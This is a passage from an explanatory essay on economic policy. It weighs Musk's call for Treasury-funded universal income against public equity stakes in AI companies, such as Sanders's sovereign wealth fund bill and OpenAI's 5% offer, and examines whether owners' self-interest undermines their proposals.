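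Liu also suspects that companies will automate more aggressively if they know the state will look after the people they replace. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find no such effect when the number of firms is fixed. But if the payments raise profits, new firms may enter the market, and in their model more competition increases excessive automation. This gives Liu's suspicion some support, though the mechanism differs from the one she describes.

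The argument has continued since Musk's post. In June, Le Monde's *Universal basic income, the utopian idea resurging in Silicon Valley* (2026) asked whether technology executives shared the motives of the philosophers and economists who had championed the idea. The column described American students at graduation ceremonies booing speakers who praised AI, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

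Philippe Van Parijs, one of those philosophers, has promoted a universal income since 1982. In *Pour éviter que l'IA ne crée de l'exclusion* (2026), an interview Le Monde published the same month, he called for combining it with lifelong training. He evidently doesn't think billionaires' enthusiasm is a reason to abandon the idea.

### Receiving an income and owning an asset

Suppose two people each receive $10,000 a year, one from the government and the other in dividends on $250,000 worth of shares in a company. They can buy the same things this year, but the shareholder can also sell the shares, borrow against them or leave them to her children, and she may have a vote in how the company is run. Her income grows without a new law if the company does well, though she may lose everything if it fails.

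Rushkoff illustrates the difference with a story about islanders who made rope and sold it to ships of the Dutch East India Company. The company obtained exclusive rights to the trade and hired the islanders to make the rope. They still earned money, but no longer owned the business. (He sets this in the 1500s, though the company was founded in 1602.) He also points out that Black American families earned a little more than half as much as white families, while the typical white household had 20 times as much wealth. Giving both groups the same yearly payment would leave most of that wealth gap in place.

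Ownership may not matter, however, if the only concern is income. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare a basic income funded by taxes on capital with "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. In their model, the two policies can produce the same distribution of after-tax income, even though the tax leaves ownership unchanged.

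For example, ten people might live in an economy where robots do all the work and one of them owns the only company, which makes a $1,000 profit. If the government taxes the profit at 40% and shares the revenue equally, each person gets $40 and the owner ends up with $640. If the government instead transfers 40% of the shares to the ten people equally, each gets $40 in dividends and the owner again has $640.

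If the company's profit then rises to $5,000, the dividends rise to $200 each, while a check fixed by law at $40 stays the same. The law could tie the check to profits, which would also bring it to $200, but Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. They also expect owners to find it easier to avoid a tax, for example by moving capital abroad, than to escape a broad distribution of ownership. They call this prediction speculative.

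It also matters which assets the public owns. Growiec and colleagues conclude that if AI can do all essential work, physical capital such as computing hardware and robots will eventually earn almost all income, and AI software almost none. By that reasoning, Hertz's chips are more valuable to share than her models. Musk would be in a strong position, since his companies own large data centers and build robots.

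Ownership does not always bring control. A public fund that held ordinary SpaceX shares could not outvote Musk, who has most of the votes. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate their universal basic capital, because inequality would otherwise return. But a share that its holder can neither sell nor effectively vote is much like a check tied to profits. It would not give people most of the freedom Rushkoff wants them to get from assets.

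### The power to turn down work

Cash can also shift power away from owners without changing what they own. Fouksman and Klein are suspicious of technology leaders, but they accept that a large enough basic income could act as a "permanent strike fund", whatever its supporters intended. Workers could live on it while they held out for better pay, or leave a bad job before finding another. The $12,000 payment discussed earlier would have replaced 60% of the average subcontracted worker's pay in Silicon Valley. Companies that relied on such workers might have had to raise wages and accept lower profits.

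Sadowski and Rushkoff feared the opposite, that public money would let companies keep underpaying workers. Either could happen, depending on the size of the payment. A driver who needs $2,000 a month but earns $1,200 from a ride-hailing app has to find better work. With a monthly check for $1,000, she can afford to keep driving, and the company keeps a cheap driver. With a check for $3,000, she can stop, and the company has to offer enough to make the work worth her time. Because a small payment can subsidize bad jobs and a large one makes them harder to fill, Musk's version would be worse for employers on this point than the modest basic income many of his critics prefer.

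There is still little evidence that payments give workers more bargaining power. In the American experiment that paid people $1,000 a month, the quality of their jobs did not improve significantly. But only 1,000 people received the money, so employers could easily hire someone else. A payment to everyone would affect the whole workforce at once. Even then, any leverage workers gained would shrink as robots became able to replace them, and disappear once employers no longer needed anyone.

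### Checks and shares together

A country can make payments and spread ownership at the same time. Paine proposed both in the 1790s. His plan would have used a tax on inheritances to give everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies, such as the one Sanders has proposed, could pay dividends to citizens alongside a tax-funded basic income.

In the podcast episode *Freedom in the Age of the Algorithm*, Van Parijs argues that Altman's recent proposals to give the public a share of AI's gains would not protect people from the misfortunes a basic income is meant to cover. Dividends fall when profits do, so a person who has just lost her job also needs a basic income that does not depend on how well AI companies are doing.

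The harder problem is political, because the payments could make wider ownership less likely. Rushkoff expects people who have enough to eat to lose interest in owning anything. Hertz is less sure, writing that a stipend can pacify people but that a population with enough to live on and no power may also revolt. Neither offers evidence from a country that has tried such payments.

Hertz's warning about entrenched wealth is a reason to start transferring shares early, even in small amounts. Under Altman's 2021 plan, companies would hand over new shares equal to 2.5% of their stock each year. If the public kept them all, it would own about 22% after ten years. The checks could start in the first year.

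## Musk's preference for Treasury payments over public stakes

In June 2026, public ownership of AI companies became a serious proposal in Washington, backed by both Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump. Musk rejected it and repeated that the government should send people money. Public stakes and federal checks could cost him very different amounts, so his answer helps test whether the checks serve his own interests.

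### Two plans for a public stake

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns the government can spend or pay to the public. Sanders would finance this one with a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in new shares, giving the Treasury 50% of each company.

Sen. Bernie Sanders wants his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund to give the public control as well as money. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the fund's shares and put its own representatives on company boards, where they could place safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders said of AI that the public "must have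 the ability to slow it down".

Two weeks earlier, Trump had told reporters aboard Air Force One that stakes in AI companies would make the public partners in the AI revolution. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said (Axios' *Trump* (2026)). In his version, companies would voluntarily donate shares to the government, and industry sources guessed at 1% to 5% of each company, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). Vice President JD Vance defended the idea on a podcast, arguing that taxes alone would not spread the wealth from AI widely enough, Digital Today reported.

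The White House did not say whether its stakes would carry votes, but an earlier deal suggests they might not. In August 2025 the government took a passive 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, without votes or board seats, according to betterthanrandom's *Wind of change*.

### Musk's answer

On 20 June, Musk wrote on X, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury." He repeated his April argument about output and the money supply, and again predicted deflation. According to BB.LV's *Elon Musk Proposed Giving Money to People* (2026), he was responding to Vance's remarks. So he was rejecting the milder plan, under which a company might give up 5% of its shares. He did not mention Sanders's 50%.

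Two days earlier, Sanders's bill had listed Musk among the industry leaders who support an AI sovereign wealth fund, citing his April post as evidence. But that post recommended checks and did not mention a fund.

Musk's reply also dealt only with money. Half of what Sanders wants is a public vote on what xAI builds, which even a very large check would not provide.

### A thousand dollars a year

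Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion. Divided among 340 million residents, that would be about $1,030 each, or a little over $4,100 for a family of four.

This sum is useful but far from a high income. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion annually, so a fund paying 5% would have to hold about $65 trillion, more than nine times Sanders's estimate.

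Even the $1,000 is uncertain. Congress would have to approve the spending, and it could use the money for health care, education or housing instead. The fund might also be short of cash. Shares produce cash only if the company pays dividends or the owner sells some of them, and the bill forbids payouts that require a sale. Munis (2026) pointed out in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* that many of the most valuable AI companies make no profit. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, which would be generous for large technology firms, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person.

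When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies kept making no money, he said the public could not lose: "We're not buying it. We're getting it." This answers the fear of losses well, but it does not explain where the cash for the checks would come from.

Sanders's fund would be inside the Treasury, so its payments would come from the Treasury too. He and Musk differ over where the Treasury should get the money.

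### What the bill would do to Musk's holdings

The bill would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It does not name specific companies.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, would almost certainly qualify. xAI had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026), though some of that presumably came from advertising on X. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing power, at $1.25 billion a month, would pass the threshold in about five days. Sanders evidently had the company in mind, since *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) names xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as his targets.

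The tax would apply only to SpaceX's AI business. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business into a new company, and only the new company would owe shares. Suppose SpaceX gave the new company's shares to its shareholders in proportion to their holdings, and Musk received 40 of every 100.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that the new company would have to pay the tax by creating 100 new shares for the Treasury, bringing the total to 200, rather than by handing over 50 existing shares. Musk would still have 40 shares, but his stake would fall from 40% to 20%. If the company was worth $300 billion, his holding would fall from $120 billion to $60 billion.

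He would also lose control. The bill requires companies to issue new shares in every class, including those with extra votes, so the Treasury would receive half of all the votes. If the new company kept SpaceX's share structure, Musk's 85% of the votes would become about 43%. He could no longer decide a vote alone, though the government would not have a majority either. The AI company also could not share officers or directors with a business outside AI, so he would have to choose between running it and running the rocket company.

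Tesla is a less certain case. Optimus meets the bill's definition of advanced robotics, but Tesla does not yet sell it to outside customers. At $20,000 a robot, Tesla would reach the threshold by selling 10,000 in a year. Its robotaxis might count sooner, because the definition includes machines that use AI to do commercial tasks without direct human control.

If Tesla had to split off its robot business, the public would own half of it. In the earlier example, Musk's existing shares and options gained $181 billion when Optimus added $1 trillion to Tesla's value, but under the bill they would gain about $90 billion. The Treasury would also receive a matching share for every share the robot company later paid its executives.

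### The same money without the shares

Congress could pay out the same $350 billion without taking a stake in anything. It could, for example, increase every federal tax by about 7%, so that a 22% income tax rate became roughly 23.5%. Musk would owe a few hundred dollars more on his SpaceX salary, though far more in a year when he exercised his stock options. If the government funded the payments with newly created money instead, he would not owe any extra tax or give up any shares.

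Musk's reasoning about inflation is fairly plausible for a payment this small. On the earlier assumptions, ordinary growth of 2.5% a year would absorb the whole $350 billion, though new money from bank lending would reduce how much of the payment that growth could absorb.

The table compares how the plans would affect an owner with 40% of an AI company. It assumes the companies are worth $14 trillion in total, all of them take part, and any public fund pays out 5% of its value each year.

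| Plan | Yearly payment per person | The 40% holding becomes | Rise in company value that would repay the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's 50% tax in shares | $1,030 | 20% | 100% |
| Donated stakes of 5% | $103 | 38% | 5.3% |
| Donated stakes of 1% | $21 | 39.6% | 1% |
| $350 billion of new money | $1,030 | 40% | None needed |

Musk's June post, which refers to the money supply, is closest to the last row. A critic who thought Musk was protecting his wealth would have predicted that choice. But the post neither recommends nor rules out funding the payments with taxes that would cost him billions.

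Trump's idea, which Musk was responding to, would have cost him much less than Sanders's bill. A 5% donation would reduce a 40% holding by two percentage points, and an owner might recover that loss if the government then treated the company well. Concern for his wealth therefore better explains opposition to Sanders's bill than opposition to Trump's idea.

### Altman's shares and Musk's checks

Sam Altman has moved in the opposite direction. "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did," he said about two weeks after Musk's April post. He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Both remarks appear in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

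The change is smaller than it sounds, since Altman's 2021 plan already had companies paying a tax in shares. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman was also pitching government stakes to Trump in early 2025.

In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. The same policy paper called for higher taxes on capital gains and a tax on automated labor, so the fund as proposed would not replace taxation. Weeks is skeptical because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funds a political group that works to defeat state AI safety laws.

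OpenAI has since discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases that figure on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. A fund paying out 5% of the stake's value each year could send every American about $6 a year. Altman wants the other leading American AI companies to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. But he told Sanders at a meeting in June that he could not support 50%, Munis reported.

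Critics saw self-interest here too. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* interprets the offer as an attempt to head off a backlash against AI and win favor with the Trump administration. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to restrict OpenAI's models. In Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby suggests that Altman may simply want the public or the government on his side.

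Weeks argues that both men's plans would distribute money through infrastructure they control. This criticism, like the image of a leash, fits computing power supplied by OpenAI better than it fits federal checks. Weeks prefers cash that an elected legislature funds through taxes, so she disagrees with Musk over who should pay.

### What would count against the charge

If critics treat one owner's proposal for checks and another's proposal for shares as equally good evidence of self-interest, no proposal could count in an owner's favor, and the charge can't be tested.

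The last column of the table suggests which ones. An owner who gives up 5% of a company breaks even if friendly treatment raises its value by 5.3%, because 95% of 1.053 is about 1. That could easily happen if the government became slower to regulate the company or quicker to buy from it. After Sanders's tax, the company would have to double in value for its owners to break even, so an owner would be very unlikely to support that bill for the money.

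Musk could also have weakened the charge without accepting any government ownership. He could have proposed funding the checks with a tax high enough to cost him far more than the checks were likely to bring back to him. The tax would have to be compulsory, since an owner can withdraw a voluntary offer once public anger fades. Alternatively, he could have promised some of his own shares to a public fund, which would not require an act of Congress.

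One news article, IBTimes UK's *Why Trillionaire Elon Musk Believes Only Bitcoin Can Survive*, reports that Musk wants governments to tax successful companies and return the money directly to citizens. If he does, that would count strongly in his favor, even if he named no tax rate. But the article does not quote him saying so, and the June post, which BB.LV reproduces at length, does not mention taxes.

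Musk's choice in June is weak evidence of his motives. He had been recommending checks since April, more than six weeks before Sanders announced his plan, so he did not invent the idea to avoid that plan. Someone who sincerely expected robots to make everything abundant would probably have given the same answer as someone protecting his shares.

### Objections from people who own no AI company

Some people without such shares also oppose public stakes. The progressive economist Dean Baker, for example, thinks AI companies are probably in a "massive bubble". He warned that a public fund could become a way "to shovel yet more money to Elon Musk" and other billionaires, Common Dreams (2026) reported.

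Sanders's fund would buy nothing, so it could not transfer public money to Musk by overpaying for shares. The objection would be strong against a fund that bought shares at inflated prices. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company, although Congress could still pay for a rescue from the rest of the budget.

The bubble matters more to the people receiving the money. If the companies lost 80% of their value, the yearly payment would drop from about $1,030 to $206. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, but households that relied on the money would bear some of them too. A fixed Treasury check would not fall with the stock market.

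The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders object for a different reason in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. They share the senator's concern about the power of AI billionaires but think public ownership would make it worse, because the government would profit when the companies did. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's stake would double in value, so the fund's managers would want to help Nvidia sell chips. Schneier and his co-author cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, those stakes have made the government more reluctant to act on climate change without making the companies greener.

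The bill tries to prevent this by directing the commission to promote safety, competition and workers' welfare. That might restrain the commissioners, but it would restrain Congress and voters less. A safety law that reduced the companies' value by 10% would cut each person's payment by about $103 a year, and the companies would be sure to advertise that. Senator Angus King similarly warned in *Debatable* (Chalfant 2026) of a "built-in conflict of interest" when the government regulates a company it partly owns.

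Taxes create a milder version of the same conflict, because the federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits and so gains when companies earn more. Musk's checks could also create a conflict. By his own reasoning, the payments avoid inflation only while robots keep raising output, so a government that had promised a high income would be reluctant to slow the robots down.

None of these critics recommends Musk's plan. Baker wants higher corporate taxes, stricter antitrust enforcement and a shorter working week. Schneier and Nathan Sanders favor taxing the energy that data centers use and having public institutions build AI models to compete with private ones. Their objections show that a person can oppose public stakes for reasons unrelated to personal wealth. But each of them proposes ways to limit the companies' power or make them pay, and Musk proposed neither in June.

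### Where the plans stand

Sanders's bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee the day he introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). It had no cosponsors at the time, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It was still in committee in mid-August. If this Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

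Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the bill in court as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). They would probably argue that taking half of a company's stock is a seizure of property that requires compensation under the Fifth Amendment, even if the bill calls it a tax.

Trump's plan was even less developed. The Congressional Research Service reported that the White House had released no details by July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the new savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Trump had ordered officials to plan such a fund in February 2025, but 16 months later it had not been set up. In July, Axios described the talks about OpenAI's 5% as very preliminary.

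## What Musk's record and interests can prove

Musk's choice of checks over shares is weak evidence of his motives, so some critics point instead to the federal spending cuts he led, his remarks about Social Security and his opposition to taxing billionaires. They doubt that a man with this record wants the government to send everyone a large check.

### Spending cuts and Social Security

In early 2025, while leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's campaign to cut federal spending, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Social Security was "the biggest Ponzi scheme of all time". Hetzner (2025) explains that Musk was worried about too few workers supporting retirees who live longer. His preferred remedy at the time was to stop payments to people who commit fraud. John Larson, a senior House Democrat, nevertheless took the remark as evidence of a plan to gut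 the program.

Musk caused more alarm on Fox Business soon afterwards by calling entitlements, the programs that pay everyone who legally qualifies, "the big one to eliminate". The White House's *FACT CHECK* (2025) quotes the whole sentence, which begins with "The waste and fraud in entitlement spending". The next day a reporter asked Musk to guarantee that benefits would continue without interruption. *Elon Musk claims 'massive' Social Security fraud* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2025) reports that he promised to be careful and said the government could preserve the programs "only by tackling waste or fraud".

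Critics who say he called for cutting legitimate benefits are therefore going beyond his words. They have a better case when they point to his numbers. He put the possible savings as high as $600 billion to $700 billion a year, but Sherman and Jacobson cite an official estimate of $233 billion to $521 billion in yearly fraud across the whole government, including pandemic programs. Social Security's improper payments came to about $72 billion over eight years, less than 1% of what it paid out, and many of those were mistakes. To save $600 billion a year from entitlements, the government would probably have had to cut benefits that people were owed.

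### Too rich and too poor

The economist Dean Baker used this record against the universal high income in *Idiot Speak*, an essay that CounterPunch republished from his blog on 20 May 2026 (Baker 2026). He accuses Musk of contradicting himself and does not discuss what Musk would earn from the checks. Baker calls Musk's claim that the country will be rich enough to pay everyone a high income "180 degrees at odds" with his claim that it is going bankrupt and needs large cuts to Social Security and Medicare.

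Musk had already answered much the same charge. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he was asked what the point of the DOGE cuts had been if robots were about to make the economy boom. Besides objecting to waste, he said he had hoped to delay national bankruptcy until AI and robots could solve the debt problem: "We just need enough time to build the AI and robots". A country can be short of money now and rich later, so cutting spending now is compatible with sending checks once the economy has grown, but Musk did not say in his April post that the checks should come later.

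The DOGE cuts could not have gained much time. Gioino (2026), in *Musk says taxing every billionaire at 100% would barely make a dent*, reports that the national debt has grown by more than $11 trillion in five years, or about $183 billion a month. Musk told Patel that one DOGE reform, requiring an explanatory code on Treasury payments, would probably save $100 billion to $200 billion a year. A year of those savings would cover at most about a month of new borrowing.

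In *AI, Guaranteed Income, and the “Which Way Is Up?” Problem*, Baker mocks news outlets for warning both that AI will eliminate all the jobs and that falling birth rates will leave too few workers. Musk has expressed both worries, and robots would ease the second. If three workers support one retiree and each worker produces $100, there is $75 for each of the four people. If there are later only two workers per retiree but each produces $200, there is about $133 for each of the three. The Intercept (2023) used this reasoning in an earlier criticism of Musk, arguing that fast enough productivity growth would outweigh the shortage of workers.

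Social Security depends on a tax on wages, which would raise very little if robots did the work. Musk could consistently believe that Social Security will fail in its present form and that a richer government will be able to pay everyone, but he would still have to explain what would replace the tax.

His distrust of government is harder to reconcile with the checks. He told Patel that government was "the biggest and worst corporation" and might be the greatest danger in AI and robotics. Ten weeks later he wanted it to provide everyone's income. An unconditional payment might appeal to someone who distrusts officials, because it leaves them less to decide. But officials would still need a reliable list of living people, and Musk complained in the Patel interview that Social Security's records list 20 million people over 115 as alive.

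In February, at least, Musk said only that some of the 20 million were receiving benefits. Baker says he claimed that all of them were. Baker's joke that the government had found just one dead recipient is also wrong. Sherman and Jacobson report that an inspector general found $298 million in payments to about 24,000 dead beneficiaries over two decades, of which the government recovered $84 million.

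### Taxes on billionaires

Musk's opposition to taxing billionaires is easier to document. In October 2021, when Senate Democrats were preparing a tax on the rising value of billionaires' unsold assets, Musk objected that "they run out of other people's money and then they come for you" (Alsever, 2021, *Elon Musk lashes out over proposed billionaire tax*). In 2023 he wrote that taxing every billionaire at 100% "barely makes a dent in the national debt". Gioino puts the combined wealth of America's 938 billionaires at $8.2 trillion, about a fifth of the debt in March 2026. Taking all of it would reduce the debt substantially, although the government could do so only once.

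In June 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a federal minimum tax on billionaires and a national fund to share the gains from AI. Musk replied with a picture comparing Newsom to the cartoon character Butt-Head, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Gavin Newsom's Billionaire Tax Plan With Brutal Meme* (2026). The picture shows contempt for Newsom, but readers can't tell from it which part of the plan Musk disliked. Weeks later he told The Economist that he was fine with paying "trillions in tax".

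Musk might also share his wealth by giving it away. Common Dreams' *Top Economist Says Elon Musk Needs to 'Pay More Taxes'* (2026) reports that in October the Berkeley economist Gabriel Zucman said Musk needed to "pay more taxes" and not just donate SpaceX shares. A large gift would cost Musk money, which would be some evidence that he isn't purely self-interested. But a giver normally chooses who benefits, whereas Congress decides how to spend tax revenue.

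The record supports the suspicion that Musk would like someone else to pay for the checks. It is weaker evidence that he doesn't want the checks at all, because a sincere supporter who expected new money to cover the cost might also oppose wealth taxes. Suppose a reader thinks Musk is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and guesses that 60% of sincere billionaires and 90% of insincere ones would fight such a tax. Learning that Musk fights it should raise the reader's estimate that he is insincere from 50% to 60%. The percentages are invented, but a fact that fits both explanations fairly well cannot change the estimate much.

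### Whether "universal" means everyone

Carter (2026) argues from Musk's politics in *Elon Musk's Universal Income Advocacy Can't Be Taken Seriously*, an August essay on the site Bad Faith Times. Carter accuses Musk of promoting white supremacy and asks whether he knows that "universal" means "everyone". Carter cites Musk's posts about migrants and his denial that the DOGE cuts caused any deaths, and suggests that Musk would limit the income to the people he values.

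Carter quotes Musk's remark that "everyone can have a penthouse" and quotes nothing from him that excludes anyone from the payments. Carter could have asked a narrower question, whether the more than 20 million US residents who are not citizens would receive federal checks. Musk has not said. Congress would decide that, and if the law covered every resident, people would receive checks whether or not Musk respected them.

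Carter guesses that Musk talks about universal high income to recover his old reputation as a technical problem-solver. That is possible, but a wish to be admired would not make the payments less useful to the people who received them.

### A forecast of ten years' standing

Critics who doubt Musk's sincerity also have to explain why he has forecast some kind of universal income since 2016 and called it necessary in 2017. The forecast is older than both Optimus and xAI, so he didn't invent it to sell either one. He repeated it after his work at DOGE, which suggests the cuts had not changed his mind.

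This consistency is better evidence that he believes the forecast than that he is disinterested. Tesla was already working on self-driving cars in 2017, and people often believe things that are good for their business. Repeating a forecast also doesn't make it more accurate. Knight quotes Musk predicting that work will be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, and nobody can check that prediction yet.

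### When a motive matters

A critic who argues from motive doubts a proposal because the person proposing it would gain from it. Philosophers call this a circumstantial ad hominem and usually treat it as a fallacy when it replaces examining the argument itself. It is more reasonable when people have to take the speaker's word for something.

Suppose a roofer says that your roof will collapse within a year. He would make money replacing it and you can't see the damage, so you should get a second opinion. But his interest doesn't make the roof safe. If he shows you the rotten beams, you can judge the danger for yourself, and his interest matters much less.

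Musk's financial interest matters differently for each of the three claims in his April post. The first, that AI will cause enough unemployment to call for a universal income, rests mostly on his word. Musk knows more about Optimus than outsiders do, but he also profits when investors believe in it. Hamilton's suspicion of forecasters who stand to gain is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but not a reason to think the claim is false.

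Other AI executives are a poor second opinion, since they share Musk's interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Fortune (2026). People who don't run AI companies are often more doubtful. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute accepted in April that AI was already reducing entry-level hiring in some industries but called mass unemployment "speculative". In an interview with Graham and Janis (2026), Baker compared AI to the internet, which destroyed many retail jobs without putting everyone out of work. These doubters may also be wrong, since owning no shares in an AI company doesn't make their forecasts accurate. Employment figures would be a better test than either group's opinion.

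The second claim, that there will be no inflation, combines an argument about output and the money supply with a forecast that output will grow fast enough. Anyone can check the argument, so Musk's interest is a reason for caution only about the forecast.

The third claim is that federal checks are the "best way" to deal with the unemployment. Musk has no private information about this, so his motive cannot show that he is wrong. It can still help a critic decide what to check, because a person who would profit from a plan may leave out what it costs others. Musk's post does leave out who would pay, and that is an equally serious fault in the proposal whoever wrote it.

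Motive matters more when a plan depends on what its author does later. If Musk had promised to pay for the checks himself, his record on taxes would be a good reason to doubt him. But Congress could send them without his cooperation, so his sincerity matters mainly because he might use his money and his social network to support or fight the taxes that would fund them.

### Judging the checks on their merits

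Widerquist distrusts Musk but still assesses his idea fairly. He expects nothing beyond "a tweet" from Trump's current or former officials. Yet he agrees with Musk that a high basic income is the best way to make the economy work for ordinary people, though he criticizes him on inflation and taxes.

Widerquist's reasons also do not depend on Musk's forecast of mass unemployment. He thinks the country needs a basic income now because of low wages and insecure work, whether or not robots ever replace everyone. He and Rossbach estimate that the cost of ending official poverty with a basic income, as a share of the economy, has fallen by more than two-thirds in half a century.

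Reason, a libertarian magazine, rejects the policy without mentioning what Musk would earn from it. It calls him "almost certainly right" that AI will push prices down, but objects that machines have been taking over human tasks for about 300 years while the total number of jobs has kept rising. In translation, where AI has been useful for years, prices fell and customers bought more. Some translators specialized in legal or medical work, some used AI to work faster, and others left the profession. A generous check would discourage people like those who left from looking for something else to do.

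Reason expects people to keep a comparative advantage even over machines that are better at everything, because a less productive worker is still useful while the more productive one has better things to do. It also expects many customers to prefer dealing with a human. But the translation example is from 2023, and AI has improved enormously since then.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee good pay either. Suppose a robot rents for $20 an hour and makes 20 repairs in that time, while a person makes four. Each robot repair costs $1, so an employer with enough robots will pay the person no more than $4 an hour. If the rent drops to $2, that limit falls to 40 cents. People might have jobs and still need the checks, unless customers paid extra for human work.

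The objection about incentives is strongest if Musk is wrong about AI. Paying people to stay home reduces what the economy can produce while it still needs their work, but would reduce it much less if robots could do nearly everything.

### A tax "designed by a mob"

Amodei openly appeals to owners' self-interest. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that AI could create enormous wealth while leaving many people with poorly paid work or none. He considers progressive taxation the natural response, either on everyone or just on AI companies. He thinks extreme inequality morally justifies such a tax, but he also warns billionaires who disagree that if they don't support a good version, they will "get a bad version designed by a mob".

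Amodei worries about fortunes large enough to control government policy. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of US output. Musk's wealth in June, $1.1 trillion, came to about 3.5%.

The appeal works like an insurance decision. Suppose a billionaire has $10 billion, and a well-designed tax would take $2 billion of it. If that tax doesn't pass, there is a 50% chance that angry voters will later impose one that takes $6 billion. The expected loss without the well-designed tax is therefore $3 billion, so the billionaire is better off accepting the $2 billion tax. The break-even point is a one-in-three chance of the harsher tax. The threat was not entirely hypothetical in 2026. Axios reported that California unions said they had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth.

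Each billionaire might prefer to let the others support the good tax. If one person's support raised its chance of passing by one percentage point, that support would be worth only $10 million to the billionaire in the example. With the same percentages, Musk's support would be worth $1.1 billion to him, because he has so much more to lose. By this reasoning, he has a stronger financial motive than anyone to propose a tax on people like himself.

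Musk named no such tax in April, but that does not settle his motive. He may not have feared a harsher one, or he may have thought that checks funded with new money would calm the public at less cost to him. He may also have believed that abundance would make taxes unimportant. Self-interest could lead an owner to any of several policies, depending on what he expects to happen.

Amodei has interests of his own. Fortune pointed out in January that Anthropic was unprofitable and had told investors it expected to break even by the end of 2028, so a tax on AI profits would have cost it little at first. He also opposes "poorly designed" wealth taxes, so he could still reject the ones that would cost him most. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If he keeps that promise, four-fifths of anything a wealth tax took from him would come out of his donations.

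Even so, the taxes Amodei has named as ways to fund a basic income would fall on owners. He suggests them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in case AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Musk would pay a higher capital gains tax whenever he sold shares at a profit. The owners might accept the tax to protect the rest of their fortunes, but the public would receive the money whatever their motive.
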